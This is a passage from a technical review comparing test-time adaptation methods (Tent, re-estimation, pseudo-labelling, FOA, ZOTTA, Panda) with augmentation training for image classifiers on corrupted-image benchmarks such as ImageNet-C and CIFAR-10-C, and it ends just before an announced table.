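With online adaptation, the ordinary network comes within a point of the unadapted augmented one (54.4 against 53.6). With a reset after each batch (episodic Tent), it falls 11 points short and does worse than with re-estimation. That second comparison is uneven, because re-estimation had four times as many images per batch and kept half the weight on the stored statistics. Tent therefore needs a long run of images with the same corruption to get close to the strongest augmentation in this comparison.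 The augmented network is well ahead again when it adapts in the same way.

### Pseudo-labelling and repeated passes

Rusak and colleagues got an adapted ordinary ResNet-50 past the unadapted augmented one. They used pseudo-labelling with their robust loss, along with their own tuned version of entropy minimisation:

| Training | Unadapted | Entropy minimisation | Robust pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
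| Ordinary | 76.7 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.6 | 42.6 | 41.7 |

With adaptation, the ordinary network's best mCE is 50.5, which is 3.1 points better than that of unadapted DeepAugment with AugMix. It is also slightly better than the 51.3 that Modas and colleagues reported for DeepAugment with PRIME, the strongest unadapted ResNet-50 discussed so far. Adapting the augmented network lowers its mCE to 41.7, 8.8 points better than the adapted ordinary network.

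The 50.5 is a full-set result from five passes over the test images, whereas entropy minimisation took one. On ImageNet-C's held-out corruptions, pseudo-labelling improved from 51.1 after the first pass to 48.9 after the fifth. If the extra passes helped as much on the test corruptions, a single pass would have reached about 52.7, still slightly better than the 53.6 for DeepAugment with AugMix. Rusak and colleagues also list an mCE of 51.2 for EATA, which makes only one pass over the test stream. Repeated passes therefore increase the lead over DeepAugment with AugMix but are probably not necessary for it.

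Adaptation needs good settings, though. Entropy minimisation worsened from 50.0 after one pass over the held-out corruptions to 53.5 after five. With a learning rate ten times higher, it reached 72.5 after one pass, worse than the unadapted network's 69.5. Pseudo-labelling scored 48.9 with batches of 128 but 53.8 with batches of 16. Rusak and colleagues chose their settings using labelled examples of the held-out corruptions, but someone adapting a network to unfamiliar damage may have no similar examples to tune on. Augmentation training also has settings, but developers fix them before deployment, so a bad choice can't make the network deteriorate during use.

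### The order reverses on CIFAR-10-C

On small images, AugMix alone beats adaptation alone. Rusak and colleagues tested several Wide ResNets, whose names give their depth and width. The errors below are averages over all 15 corruptions and five severities:

| Network | Parameters | Unadapted | Re-estimated | Entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 28-10 | 36 million | 26.5% | 14.4% | 13.3% |
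| Ordinary, 26-16 | 93 million | 24.2% | 12.2% | 11.2% |
| Ordinary, 26-1 | 1.5 million | 25.8% | 18.7% | 13.1% |
| AugMix, 40-2 | 2.2 million | 11.2% | 10.8% | 8.5% |

The usual comparison is between the ordinary 28-10 network, which has an error of 13.3% after adaptation, and an AugMix network with one sixteenth as many parameters, which has an error of 11.2% without adaptation. The largest ordinary network only matches the AugMix network, despite having about 42 times as many parameters. Size doesn't explain the result, because the smallest ordinary network, which is closest in size to the AugMix network, has an error of 13.1% after adaptation.

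The 13.3% error doesn't depend on repeated passes either. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* adapted the same 28-10 network online in 2026, using each batch of 200 images once. Averaged over the five severities, its errors are about 26.5% without adaptation, 14.4% with re-estimation and 13.3% with Tent, the same as Rusak and colleagues found.

The reversal seems to come mainly from AugMix being much more effective on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, the AugMix network's error is 58% lower than the ordinary 28-10 network's, while on ImageNet-C, AugMix lowers a ResNet-50's mCE by only 15%. The benefit of the best adaptation in these experiments varies less, with reductions of 50% on CIFAR-10-C and 34% on ImageNet-C. Part of the contrast may also come from architectural differences between the ordinary and AugMix networks on CIFAR-10-C.

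AugMix and adaptation are good at different corruptions. The adapted 28-10 network has a much lower error than the unadapted AugMix network on pixelated images (11.1% against 16.8%), a somewhat lower one on altered contrast, and a very slightly lower one on fog and Gaussian noise. AugMix is better on the other 11 corruptions, especially glass blur (17.1% against 25.5%), impulse noise (13.3% against 20.6%) and JPEG compression (11.9% against 18.9%). This suggests that combining the two could help, and the adapted AugMix network does have the lowest error in the table, at 8.5%.

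Re-estimation alone lowers the AugMix network's average error by only 0.4 points, and it raises the error on ten of the 15 corruptions. The average improves mostly because the error on pixelation falls from 16.8% to 10.1% and on Gaussian noise from 19.1% to 14.1%. Adding entropy minimisation lowers the average by another 2.3 points and leaves no corruption with a higher error than before adaptation. For the ordinary 28-10 network, by contrast, re-estimation accounts for 12.1 of the 13.2 points by which adaptation lowers the average error.

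### Where test-time training stands

Most of these comparisons use methods that adapt a finished network, not test-time training. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 26-layer ResNet at severity 5, with full-set adaptation for every method:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Test-time training | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| Re-estimation | 17.3% | 42.6% |
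| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Test-time training more than halved the error on CIFAR-10-C, but so did re-estimation, a much simpler method.

Rusak and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with an 18-layer ResNet. Online test-time training had an error of 66.3%, compared with 62.5% for ordinary pseudo-labelling after one pass and 61.9% for robust pseudo-labelling after four. They point out that the comparison isn't equal, because test-time training adapted to one image at a time and used group normalisation, while their network adapted to batches and used batch normalisation. Test-time training did much better on images with altered contrast, where its error was 64.7%. Robust pseudo-labelling had an error of 93.2% on those images, barely better than the unadapted network's 96.6%. Nearly all the pseudo-labels for them were wrong at the start, whereas the rotation labels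 used in test-time training are always correct.

Later test-time training did better on small images. TTT++ had an error of 9.8% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 12.4% for Rusak and colleagues' entropy minimisation on a network of the same design. The AugMix network had an error of 11.2% without adaptation and 8.5% with it, but it differs too much from the TTT++ network for a firm ranking. TTT++ also does not purely replace augmentation with adaptation, because its contrastive task trains the network on altered views of each image before deployment.

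None of these experiments ran test-time training on a network that had been trained with AugMix or DeepAugment. The evidence that adaptation adds to the gains from augmentation comes instead from re-estimation, entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling.

### How much of the two gains survives in combination

If adaptation and augmentation training fixed entirely different errors, the gain from using both would equal the sum of their separate gains. The table compares that sum with the actual gain. The first two rows use results from Schneider and colleagues, the third from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two from Rusak and colleagues. Gains are in mCE points, except in the last row, which uses percentage points of error.

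| Combination | Augmentation alone | Adaptation alone | Sum | Both together | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, re-estimation | 11.4 | 14.5 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 99% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix, re-estimation | 23.1 | 14.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 83% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix, online Tent | 23.1 | 22.3 | 45.4 | 33.2 | 73% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix, pseudo-labelling | 23.1 | 26.2 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 71% |
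| CIFAR-10-C: AugMix, entropy minimisation | 15.3 | 13.2 | 28.5 | 18.0 | 63% |

In every row, the combination beats either method alone. Only AugMix with re-estimation on ImageNet-C gains almost as much as the two separate gains added together, and the combined gain is a smaller share of that sum when the separate gains are larger. The CIFAR-10-C comparison is rougher because its networks have different designs, but using the small 26-1 network as the ordinary baseline also gives 63%.

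In the first two rows, Schneider and colleagues adapted the ordinary network to 50,000 images but the augmented ones to 4,096. This mismatch makes little difference. With eight images for every network, combining re-estimation with AugMix gives 92% of the sum of the separate gains, and combining it with DeepAugment and AugMix gives 81%. Zhang and colleagues' results, with 256 images for both networks, give 82% for re-estimation with DeepAugment and AugMix.

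Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because both methods correct errors from the same limited set. On CIFAR-10-C, the separate gains add up to 28.5 points, but the ordinary network's error was only 26.5%. A similar limit applies on ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50 misclassifies about 23.9% of clean photographs. If its error were no higher on corrupted ones, dividing that figure by AlexNet's error on each corruption and averaging the results would give an mCE of about 31. Subtracting the full sum of gains for pseudo-labelling from the starting mCE of 76.7 would give 27.4, which would require the network to classify corrupted photographs better than clean ones.

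A more reasonable standard is to suppose that each remedy removes a fixed fraction of whatever error it finds. For an unadapted error E₀, an error Eₐ with augmentation alone and an error Eₜ with adaptation alone, the expected error with both is

E₀ · (Eₐ / E₀) · (Eₜ / E₀) = Eₐ · Eₜ / E₀

For DeepAugment with AugMix and re-estimation, this gives 53.6 × 62.2 / 76.7 = 43.5, slightly better than the actual mCE of 45.4. The difference is larger for stronger adaptation:

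| Combination | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix, re-estimation | 53.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix, re-estimation | 43.5 | 45.4 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix, online Tent | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix, pseudo-labelling | 35.3 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C: AugMix, entropy minimisation | 5.6% | 8.5% |

Every combination does worse than expected except AugMix with re-estimation, which does better. Limited room for improvement does not fully explain this pattern, so augmentation and adaptation probably correct some of the same problems.

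Augmentation adds less as adaptation improves, but it still helped considerably even with the best adaptation in these papers. DeepAugment with AugMix improves an unadapted ResNet-50 by 23.1 points. The gain falls to 16.8 points when the augmented and ordinary networks both use re-estimation, 10.9 when both use online Tent and 8.8 when both use pseudo-labelling. On CIFAR-10-C, adaptation reduces the benefit of AugMix from 15.3 points to 4.8.

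Adaptation likewise helps an augmentation-trained network less. Pseudo-labelling improves the ordinary ResNet-50 by 26.2 points and the augmented one by 11.9. Re-estimation alone provides most of the augmented network's gain, taking it from 53.6 to 45.4. Training on pseudo-labels adds another 3.7 points, compared with 11.7 for the ordinary network. If tuning is difficult or an unstable update would do serious harm, augmentation training followed by re-estimation may be the better choice.

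### What 2025 and 2026 have added

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full four-cell comparison on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C. The 2026 CIFAR-10-C study confirms the results for the ordinary network but did not test an augmentation-trained one. The evidence that the gains only partly add up therefore still dates from 2020 to 2022.

The closest recent experiment is in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025). Its method, TACT, uses altered copies of a test image to find features that do not determine the label, then reduces their influence. TACT still helped networks trained with augmentation. Accuracy rose from 41.8% to 43.3% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other artwork, and from 63.0% to 63.3% on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. On tissue images from different hospitals, the gain was about three points. None of these datasets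 tests the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and the experiment did not measure how much the gains from augmentation and adaptation overlap.

How much the gains from adaptation and augmentation overlap may well depend on the kind of shift. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-R, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 63.9%, which online Tent reduced to 57.7% and training with DeepAugment and AugMix reduced to 53.2%. Adaptation alone was further from matching augmentation there than on ImageNet-C. But combining the two reduced the error to 46.9%, a gain of 17.0 points, which is almost exactly the sum of the separate gains (6.2 and 10.7).

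A new comparison would also need to start from a network trained with a modern recipe. The ordinary ResNet-50, with an mCE of 76.7, was trained with almost no augmentation, while the modern recipe that Yang and colleagues tested already includes a good deal and gives an mCE of 66.5. If adaptation helps such a network less, as it did the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the 26-point improvement from pseudo-labelling overstates what it would do for a network trained today.

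## Does a more robust starting model gain less from adaptation?

A more robust starting model usually gains fewer accuracy points from adaptation. The last section's ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix gained less than half as much from pseudo-labelling as the ordinary one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* that good practice in augmentation "can be bad for test-time adaptation". But the augmented networks in their experiments still finished with the highest accuracy, which is evidence against leaving out AugMix when training a network that will be adapted. The reason for the smaller gain still matters, because a network that has little accuracy left to recover is in a much better position than one that has become hard to adapt.

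### Networks at every stage of training

Zhao and colleagues saved copies (checkpoints) of a ResNet-26 throughout its training on CIFAR-10, then adapted each one to CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 with several methods, including re-estimation, Tent and SHOT. SHOT uses pseudo-labels and entropy to retrain the feature layers while the final layer stays fixed. Checkpoints that were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate afterwards. SHOT sometimes made the weakest checkpoints worse.

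They then trained the network in five ways, again saving checkpoints during training: with no augmentation, with random crops and flips, with crops, flips and Mixup, with AugMix, and with PixMix. They used what they call oracle model selection to keep badly chosen settings from determining the result. For each batch, the adaptation method takes up to 50 steps, and they use the true labels to choose which step's version of the network to keep. They then reset the network to its original state. This selection would be impossible in deployment, but it estimates the best each method could do.

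Training with AugMix or PixMix made the network much more robust before adaptation, and adaptation then added only a little. Networks trained with no augmentation or just crops and flips gained far more. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with a Wide ResNet-40-2, and with SHOT on a compact transformer. Among fully trained networks, though, those trained with AugMix and PixMix were still the most accurate after adaptation, so these augmentations are "bad for adaptation" only in the sense that they reduce the gain.

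### Less room or less adaptable features?

A small gain from adaptation has at least two possible explanations. The augmented network may have less lost accuracy to recover, or augmentation may have changed its features so that adaptation recovers a smaller share of the loss. The recovered share, which is the gain divided by the accuracy lost to corruption, helps distinguish these explanations. As networks become more robust, it should stay about the same if only the amount of lost accuracy differs, and fall if the features adapt less well.

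Comparing checkpoints that have the same accuracy on corrupted images does not settle the question, because their accuracy on clean images may differ. In a made-up example, a fully trained ordinary network scores 94% on clean images and 56% on corrupted ones, while an AugMix checkpoint from early in training scores 65% and 56%. If adaptation recovers 60% of the accuracy lost to corruption in both, the ordinary network reaches about 79% and the AugMix checkpoint about 61%. The AugMix features would look much less adaptable even though adaptation recovered the same share of the loss. Zhao and colleagues plot accuracy on corrupted images before adaptation against accuracy after it, so their comparison has this problem.

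On ImageNet-C, the share can be worked out for re-estimation. The table combines the corrupted accuracies that Schneider and colleagues measured with the clean accuracies that Modas and colleagues reported for what appear to be the same ResNet-50s:

| Training | Clean | Corrupted, unadapted | Corrupted, re-estimated | Gain | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 50.7% | 11.5 | 31% |
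| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 59.8% | 11.5 | 39% |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 52.6% | 61.2% | 8.6 | 36% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 75.8% | 58.1% | 64.5% | 6.4 | 36% |

The robust networks recovered a slightly larger share of their loss than the ordinary one did, and AugMix did not reduce the gain in points. Results for pseudo-labelling are similar, although only mCE is available for it. Full recovery would mean an mCE of about 31, so pseudo-labelling recovered about 57% of the ordinary network's loss and 53% of the loss of the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Having less loss to recover therefore explains nearly all of the smaller gain on ImageNet-C.

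The results look different on CIFAR-10-C, where Zhao and colleagues ran their augmentation experiment. If the ordinary and AugMix Wide ResNets from the last section both misclassify about 5% of clean images, entropy minimisation recovered 62% of the accuracy that the ordinary network lost to corruption, but only 44% for the AugMix network. Re-estimation alone recovered 57% for the ordinary network and 6% for the AugMix network. The networks differ in size, but a drop that large is hard to explain by the AugMix network having less lost accuracy to recover.

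Part of the drop may occur because re-estimation can itself add error, for reasons that have little to do with augmentation. When Zhao and colleagues tested re-estimation on CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs without added corruption, the error rose from 12.8% to 19.0%. Small batches give noisy statistics, and these photographs had no corruption to correct for. Under heavy noise, an ordinary network gains far more from re-estimation than it loses, but an AugMix network has less shift to correct, so the added error can cancel most of the benefit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the compact transformer showed the same pattern and has no stored batch-norm statistics to replace.

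Rusak and colleagues have argued that less adaptable features explain a smaller gain in another case. They adapted a Wide ResNet that had been trained with UDA-SS on clean and corrupted images together. Its error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 27.7% to 16.7%, while the error of an ordinary network of the same design fell from 24.2% to 11.2%. They suggest that the first network's weights were already a compromise between the two kinds of image. But its average accuracy on clean images was only 82.6%, and adaptation raised its accuracy on corrupted images to 83.3%, so it had recovered all the accuracy it lost to corruption. The ordinary network, after adaptation, was still 7.7 points below its clean accuracy of 96.5%. Low clean accuracy therefore explains the UDA-SS network's smaller gain at least as well as inflexible features do.

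A more direct test would be to train the same small set of parameters, such as the batch-norm scales and shifts, on corrupted images with their true labels, once for an ordinary network and once for an AugMix one. If the AugMix network still recovered a smaller share, its features would be the limit; if both recovered the same share, the unlabelled loss would be. Zhao and colleagues' oracle doesn't provide this test, because it uses labels only to choose between updates produced by an unlabelled loss.

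### Starting models that are worse

Adversarially trained networks are an exception to the rule that a model with higher accuracy before adaptation also has higher accuracy after it. Like the ALP network that Sun and colleagues tested, they resist deliberate attacks but lose accuracy on clean photographs. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested them as a defence against malicious images slipped into a test batch. On ImageNet-C, two adversarially trained ResNet-50s started about 10 points below the standard one. After adaptation, they roughly matched it on average and beat it by roughly 10 points at severity 5.

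On CIFAR-10-C, adapted adversarially trained networks also beat the adapted standard network, in one case by about 5 points. On CIFAR-100-C, they did better than the unadapted standard network but worse than the adapted one. Low clean accuracy may again be part of the reason. The adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks that Wu and colleagues tested on clean images scored 60% to 67%, compared with 79% for a standard Wide ResNet.

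Adaptation even helped these networks on clean images. Soft pseudo-labelling raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.4 points for four CIFAR-10 networks and 4.2 points for four CIFAR-100 networks. One of them went from 65.9% to 74.1%. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training fits the batch-norm layers to perturbed images, so clean images are a distribution shift for these networks. That explanation seems incomplete, because re-estimating the batch-norm statistics without any training lowered clean accuracy for seven of the eight networks. Most of the improvement must have come from training the batch-norm scales and shifts. The networks' features could therefore support higher clean accuracy than the networks reached before adaptation.

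In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged the starting model by adding random noise of increasing strength to its weights before adapting it. They tested four methods in which a teacher copy of the network guides a student copy, on test streams that repeated the usual sequence 20 times. In most cases, noisier weights led to worse performance after adaptation. The paper's proposed change, keeping the teacher's weights fixed throughout, made some methods less sensitive to the damage and left others about as sensitive as before.

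Sójka and colleagues say this agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding, and it does support the general link between a better starting model and a better result after adaptation. But it is weak evidence about augmentation. Random noise in the weights damages the features themselves and probably lowers clean accuracy too, so either explanation would predict a poor result after adaptation. An adversarially trained network also starts with low accuracy, but its features are intact and adaptation can make better use of them.

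### Pretraining on billions of images

Training on far more images can also make a network more robust. Schneider and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Re-estimation did not improve its robustness, and it worsened that of a still larger version, raising mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. They concluded that pretraining at this scale might make adaptation unnecessary.

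Rusak and colleagues showed that a more robust starting model doesn't gain less from adaptation. They lowered the same network's mCE by almost 11 points with pseudo-labelling. The table gives the mCE of three ResNeXt-101s with the same architecture. Two of the re-estimated scores come from Rusak and colleagues, and the one for DeepAugment with AugMix comes from Schneider and colleagues.

| Training of ResNeXt-101 | Unadapted | Re-estimated | Pseudo-labelling |
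|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.8 | 43.2 |
| 3.5 billion images, then ImageNet | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.9 |
| ImageNet, DeepAugment + AugMix | 44.5 | 38.0 | 34.8 |

The augmented network starts with a lower mCE than the pretrained network and still gains 6.5 points from re-estimation, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain why re-estimation fails on the pretrained network. A more likely reason is that the Instagram images, like other pictures scraped from the web, already included such corruptions, so the network depends less on the statistics of clean pictures. Pseudo-labelling still helps because it also changes what the network does with its normalised features.

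For these corruptions at least, augmentation prepared the network for adaptation better than large-scale pretraining did. In the table, the network pretrained on 3.5 billion images beats the baseline by 14.9 points of mCE without adaptation, but by only 2.3 once both adapt with pseudo-labelling. The advantage of DeepAugment with AugMix also shrinks, from 22.1 points to 8.4, but it remains substantial and required no extra photographs.

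The strongest network that Rusak and colleagues adapted was an EfficientNet-L2 with 480 million parameters, about 18 times as many as ResNet-50. It was trained with Noisy Student, in which a teacher network labels 300 million extra images and a student network then trains on them with added noise. Pseudo-labelling lowered its mCE from 28.3 to 22.0 (a plain error of 17.1%), and its error on clean images was 11.6%. By a rough conversion from mCE, adaptation removed a little under half of the extra error caused by corruption. The gain of 6.3 points is much smaller than the ordinary ResNet-50's 26.2, but the share of extra error removed is only about ten percentage points lower.

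### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. They normally use layer normalisation, which rules out re-estimation, the easiest source of gains. Many of them start out much more robust than a ResNet. Zhao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 help separate the effects of robustness and normalisation:

| Network | Unadapted error | Tent, online | Test-time training, online |
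|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26, batch norm | 44.3% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| ResNet-26, group norm | 30.9% | 36.8% | 20.2% |
| ViT-Small, layer norm | 14.2% | 8.1% | 5.9% |

The group-norm ResNet starts with an error 13 points lower than the batch-norm one, and test-time training brings both to the same error. The group-norm network gains less only because group normalisation had already avoided some of the damage. Tent, however, made the group-norm network worse. ViT-Small's robust start didn't make it hard to adapt. It has the lowest starting error of the three, and test-time training removed 58% of that error, a slightly larger fraction than for the batch-norm ResNet.

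Rusak and colleagues saw a similar effect of normalisation in a small Wide ResNet. Adaptation reduced its error on CIFAR-10-C from 18.6% to 18.0% at best with group normalisation, and from 25.8% to 13.1% with batch normalisation. The batch-normalised network therefore had the higher error before adaptation but the lower error afterwards.

Sójka and colleagues' results on long ImageNet-C streams at severity 5 are less encouraging for transformers. Even with the learning rate chosen using true labels, the best of their teacher-student variants raised the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 39.8% to 43.5% and that of a Swin-T from 28.3% to 30.9%. A ResNeXt-50, which has batch normalisation, went from 21.1% to 42.7%, finishing nearly 12 points above the Swin-T after starting about seven points below it.

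Other methods do better on transformers. Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, introduced FOA, which changes no weights and computes no gradients. It adds a prompt, a few extra input vectors, alongside the image patches and searches for values that help. For each batch, FOA does the following:

1. It draws several candidate prompts from a normal distribution.
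2. It runs the batch through the network once with each candidate and shifts the final features towards the average for clean images.
3. It scores each candidate by the entropy of the predictions plus λ · Σ (‖μᵢ − μᵢˢ‖ + ‖σᵢ − σᵢˢ‖), where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the features in layer i for this batch, and μᵢˢ and σᵢˢ are the same quantities for clean images. A low score is good.
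4. It outputs the predictions from the best candidate and moves the distribution towards the prompts that scored well.

The clean statistics can come from as few as 32 unlabelled images. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, FOA reached 66.3% accuracy with a ViT-Base, compared with 59.6% for Tent. With the network's weights stored in 8 bits instead of 32, FOA reached 63.5%. Such compressed networks often can't pass gradients back through their layers, which rules out Tent and most similar methods.

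Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ZOTTA*, also avoid ordinary gradient computation, but they do update the network's weights. ZOTTA estimates the gradient by nudging the parameters θ in random directions u and measuring how the loss L changes:

g ≈ average over u of [L(θ + cu) − L(θ − cu)] / (2c) · u

where c is the size of the nudge. The estimate is very noisy if it has to cover all 38,000 or so normalisation parameters in a ViT-Base. ZOTTA therefore updates only layers whose features clearly separate clean images from corrupted ones, and it replaces entropy with a loss that aligns test features with clean ones. *FOZO* (2026) applies the same kind of gradient estimate to prompts.

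In the ZOTTA experiments, the same ViT-Base had an accuracy of 55.5% before adaptation and the following accuracies after it:

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|
| Tent | 59.6% |
| FOA, limited to as many passes as ZOTTA | 62.4% |
| SAR | 62.7% |
| EATA | 66.5% |
| ZOTTA | 66.6% |
| DeYO | 68.2% |

DeYO selects which images to learn from partly by measuring how much a prediction changes when the object in the image is scrambled. It added 12.7 points of accuracy to a network that already classified more than half of the heavily corrupted images correctly.

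Tent's low average comes largely from fog, where its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 2.3%. On the other 14 corruptions, its accuracy rose by an average of about nine points. A robust starting model evidently doesn't protect against failures like the one on fog.

ZOTTA's results for individual corruptions also bear on whether gains depend on how much room there is to improve, because they come from a single network. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 66.0% on altered contrast and from 35.6% to 57.8% on glass blur, the two corruptions on which the unadapted network did worst. On brightness, where it did best, accuracy rose only from 77.7% to 80.5%. Augmentation did not cause this difference, since adaptation started from the same features for every corruption.

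### CLIP

CLIP learned from a very large set of captioned images to give an image and its caption similar features. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a frog" and picks the closest. It needs no training on the benchmark's labels, which makes it very flexible. But it is not especially robust, and the usual adaptation methods help it surprisingly little.

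A small gain from adaptation is not always a sign of a robust start, because some models with plenty of room to improve also gain little. *Panda* (Deng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tent raised one CLIP model's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 from 59.0% to only 62.8%. The ordinary Wide ResNet in the 2026 study of Tent started at almost the same level, 56.5%, and reached 81.4%. On ImageNet-C, a CLIP model with smaller patches had 24.5% accuracy before adaptation, 25.3% with Tent and 31.8% with SAR.

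Deng and colleagues blame prediction bias. Under a given corruption, CLIP assigns far too many images to a few classes. Entropy minimisation then strengthens the bias by making the model more confident in those predictions. Averaging over AugMix-style copies of the test image doesn't reliably help either, because every copy still contains the corruption. It reduced the bias for four of the 15 corruptions and increased it for the other 11.

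Their method, Panda, uses augmentation to isolate the corruption instead. It cuts all the images in a batch into patches, shuffles the patches and reassembles them into a few new pictures. These contain no recognisable objects but are just as noisy or blurred as the originals. Panda averages their features to get a vector n̄ and subtracts it from the features v of every image. If t_c stands for the text features of class c, the score for that class becomes

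v · t_c − β · n̄ · t_c

where β sets the strength of the correction. The subtracted term is the same for every image in the batch. If the corruption alone resembles a frog, every image loses some of its score for "frog", and the classes that don't resemble the corruption lose less.

Deng and colleagues combined Panda with nine adaptation methods. It improved all nine on all three benchmarks and added less than 10% to the running time. Tent gained the most on CIFAR-10-C, where its accuracy rose from 62.8% to 71.1%. The improvements were smaller on ImageNet-C, where the best combination, SAR with Panda, reached 32.4%. Even with Panda, CLIP was ten points less accurate than the adapted Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, although it had been slightly more accurate before adaptation.

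## Why may online adaptation leave accuracy unrecovered?

Online adaptation falls short of clean accuracy even on an easy test stream, with one corruption at a time, well-shuffled classes and large batches. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* ran this kind of test in 2026. It adapted a Wide ResNet-28-10 to each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, starting from a fresh copy of the network each time. The network came from RobustBench, a public collection of trained models. *Tent Example*, an online demonstration of Tent, gives a clean accuracy of 94.78% for RobustBench's default network of this design. The recovered shares below use that figure:

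| Severity | Unadapted accuracy | Re-estimated | Tent | Share recovered by re-estimation | Share recovered by Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% | 44% | 50% |
| 2 | 81.34% | 88.33% | 89.12% | 52% | 58% |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% | 58% | 64% |
| 4 | 67.64% | 83.38% | 84.79% | 58% | 63% |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% | 60% | 65% |

At severity 5, Tent recovers about two thirds of the lost accuracy and leaves the network 13.4 points below its clean accuracy. Re-estimation accounts for most of the recovery at every severity.

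Tent's accuracy gains vary widely by corruption family. Averaged over all five severities, they were 28.0 points on noise, 15.4 on blur, 8.4 on digital corruptions and 5.1 on weather. The unadapted network is more accurate on weather and digital corruptions, so there is less accuracy to recover. On the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%, recovering 59% of the accuracy lost to the corruption.

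Tent lowered accuracy in six mild conditions out of the 75: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Re-estimation lowered it in the same six and in fog at severity 2. The unadapted network was already right at least 90% of the time in these conditions. The losses were small. On the mildest brightness change, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and re-estimation by 0.8.

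### Information that the corruption destroys

Researchers can estimate how much information a corruption destroys by training a network on the corrupted images with their true labels and comparing its accuracy with clean accuracy. Eastwood and colleagues did this on EMNIST-DA, a set of handwritten characters in 47 classes with shifts such as blur and changed colours. Their network scored 89.4% on clean characters and 29.5% on shifted ones. Training with labels raised accuracy on the shifted characters to 86.8%, so the shifts had destroyed very little of the information the network needed. Even on the most damaging shift, training with labels raised accuracy from 3.8% to 85.7%.

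This reference point is useful but is not a strict ceiling, because the labelled network has limited data and can overfit. On CIFAR-10-C, Eastwood and colleagues' unlabelled method, BUFR, did better than training with labels. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 57.8% to 89.4%, against 95.3% on clean images before adaptation, and so recovered 84% of the accuracy lost to corruption. Re-estimation recovered 60% in the same network, the same share as in the 2026 study. BUFR went over the test images many times and used some labelled ones to choose its settings, so comparing it with online Tent isn't fair. But its result shows that the corrupted images still contain the information needed to recover much of the accuracy that re-estimation doesn't.

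A fixed network that Siedel and colleagues trained with generated and repainted images classifies 93.5% of CIFAR-10-C correctly, averaged over all severities. Tent misclassified 13.3% by the same average in the 2026 study. Since the fixed network misclassifies only 6.5%, lost information can explain at most about half of Tent's errors, and probably much less, because some of the images the fixed network misclassifies would be hard even without corruption.

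Augmentation training can't restore information destroyed by corruption either, but a network trained on corrupted images with true labels can learn to rely on details that tend to survive.

### What means and variances leave behind

Re-estimation changes only two numbers per channel. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, worked out exactly which shifts this can undo. If x is the activation of a channel at some position in a clean image, the corrupted version has to be

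x̂ = a·x + b

with the same a and b at every position and in every image. Re-estimation then restores the original activations perfectly. If a and b vary across the picture, or between pictures, it applies a single average correction that may be wrong everywhere.

Some corruptions nearly meet this condition. Lowering contrast, for example, pulls every pixel towards the image's average. Glass blur instead swaps neighbouring pixels, which no rescaling can reverse. Su and colleagues' results on ImageNet-C at severity 5 fit this account. Re-estimation cut the error from 89.6% to 50.9% on contrast and from 64.8% to 42.2% on fog, but only from 90.5% to 83.6% on glass blur and from 82.2% to 81.3% on defocus blur.

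The same experiments suggest that lost information does not explain the poor results on blur. Su and colleagues' method, TTAC++, stores the mean and covariance of each class's features from training and pulls the test features towards them, while also training on pseudo-labels. It cut the error to 62.2% on glass blur and 58.1% on defocus blur. At least 20 points of the error that re-estimation left on each type of blur could therefore have been removed using the same stream.

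Eastwood and colleagues tested more directly how much it helps to match more than means and variances. Their method stores a histogram of each feature's values on clean images. During adaptation, it trains the feature layers until the histograms on the test images look the same, as measured by a symmetric form of the KL divergence. BUFR does this from the bottom up, training the earliest layers first and adding later ones in stages. The table gives accuracy on EMNIST-DA:

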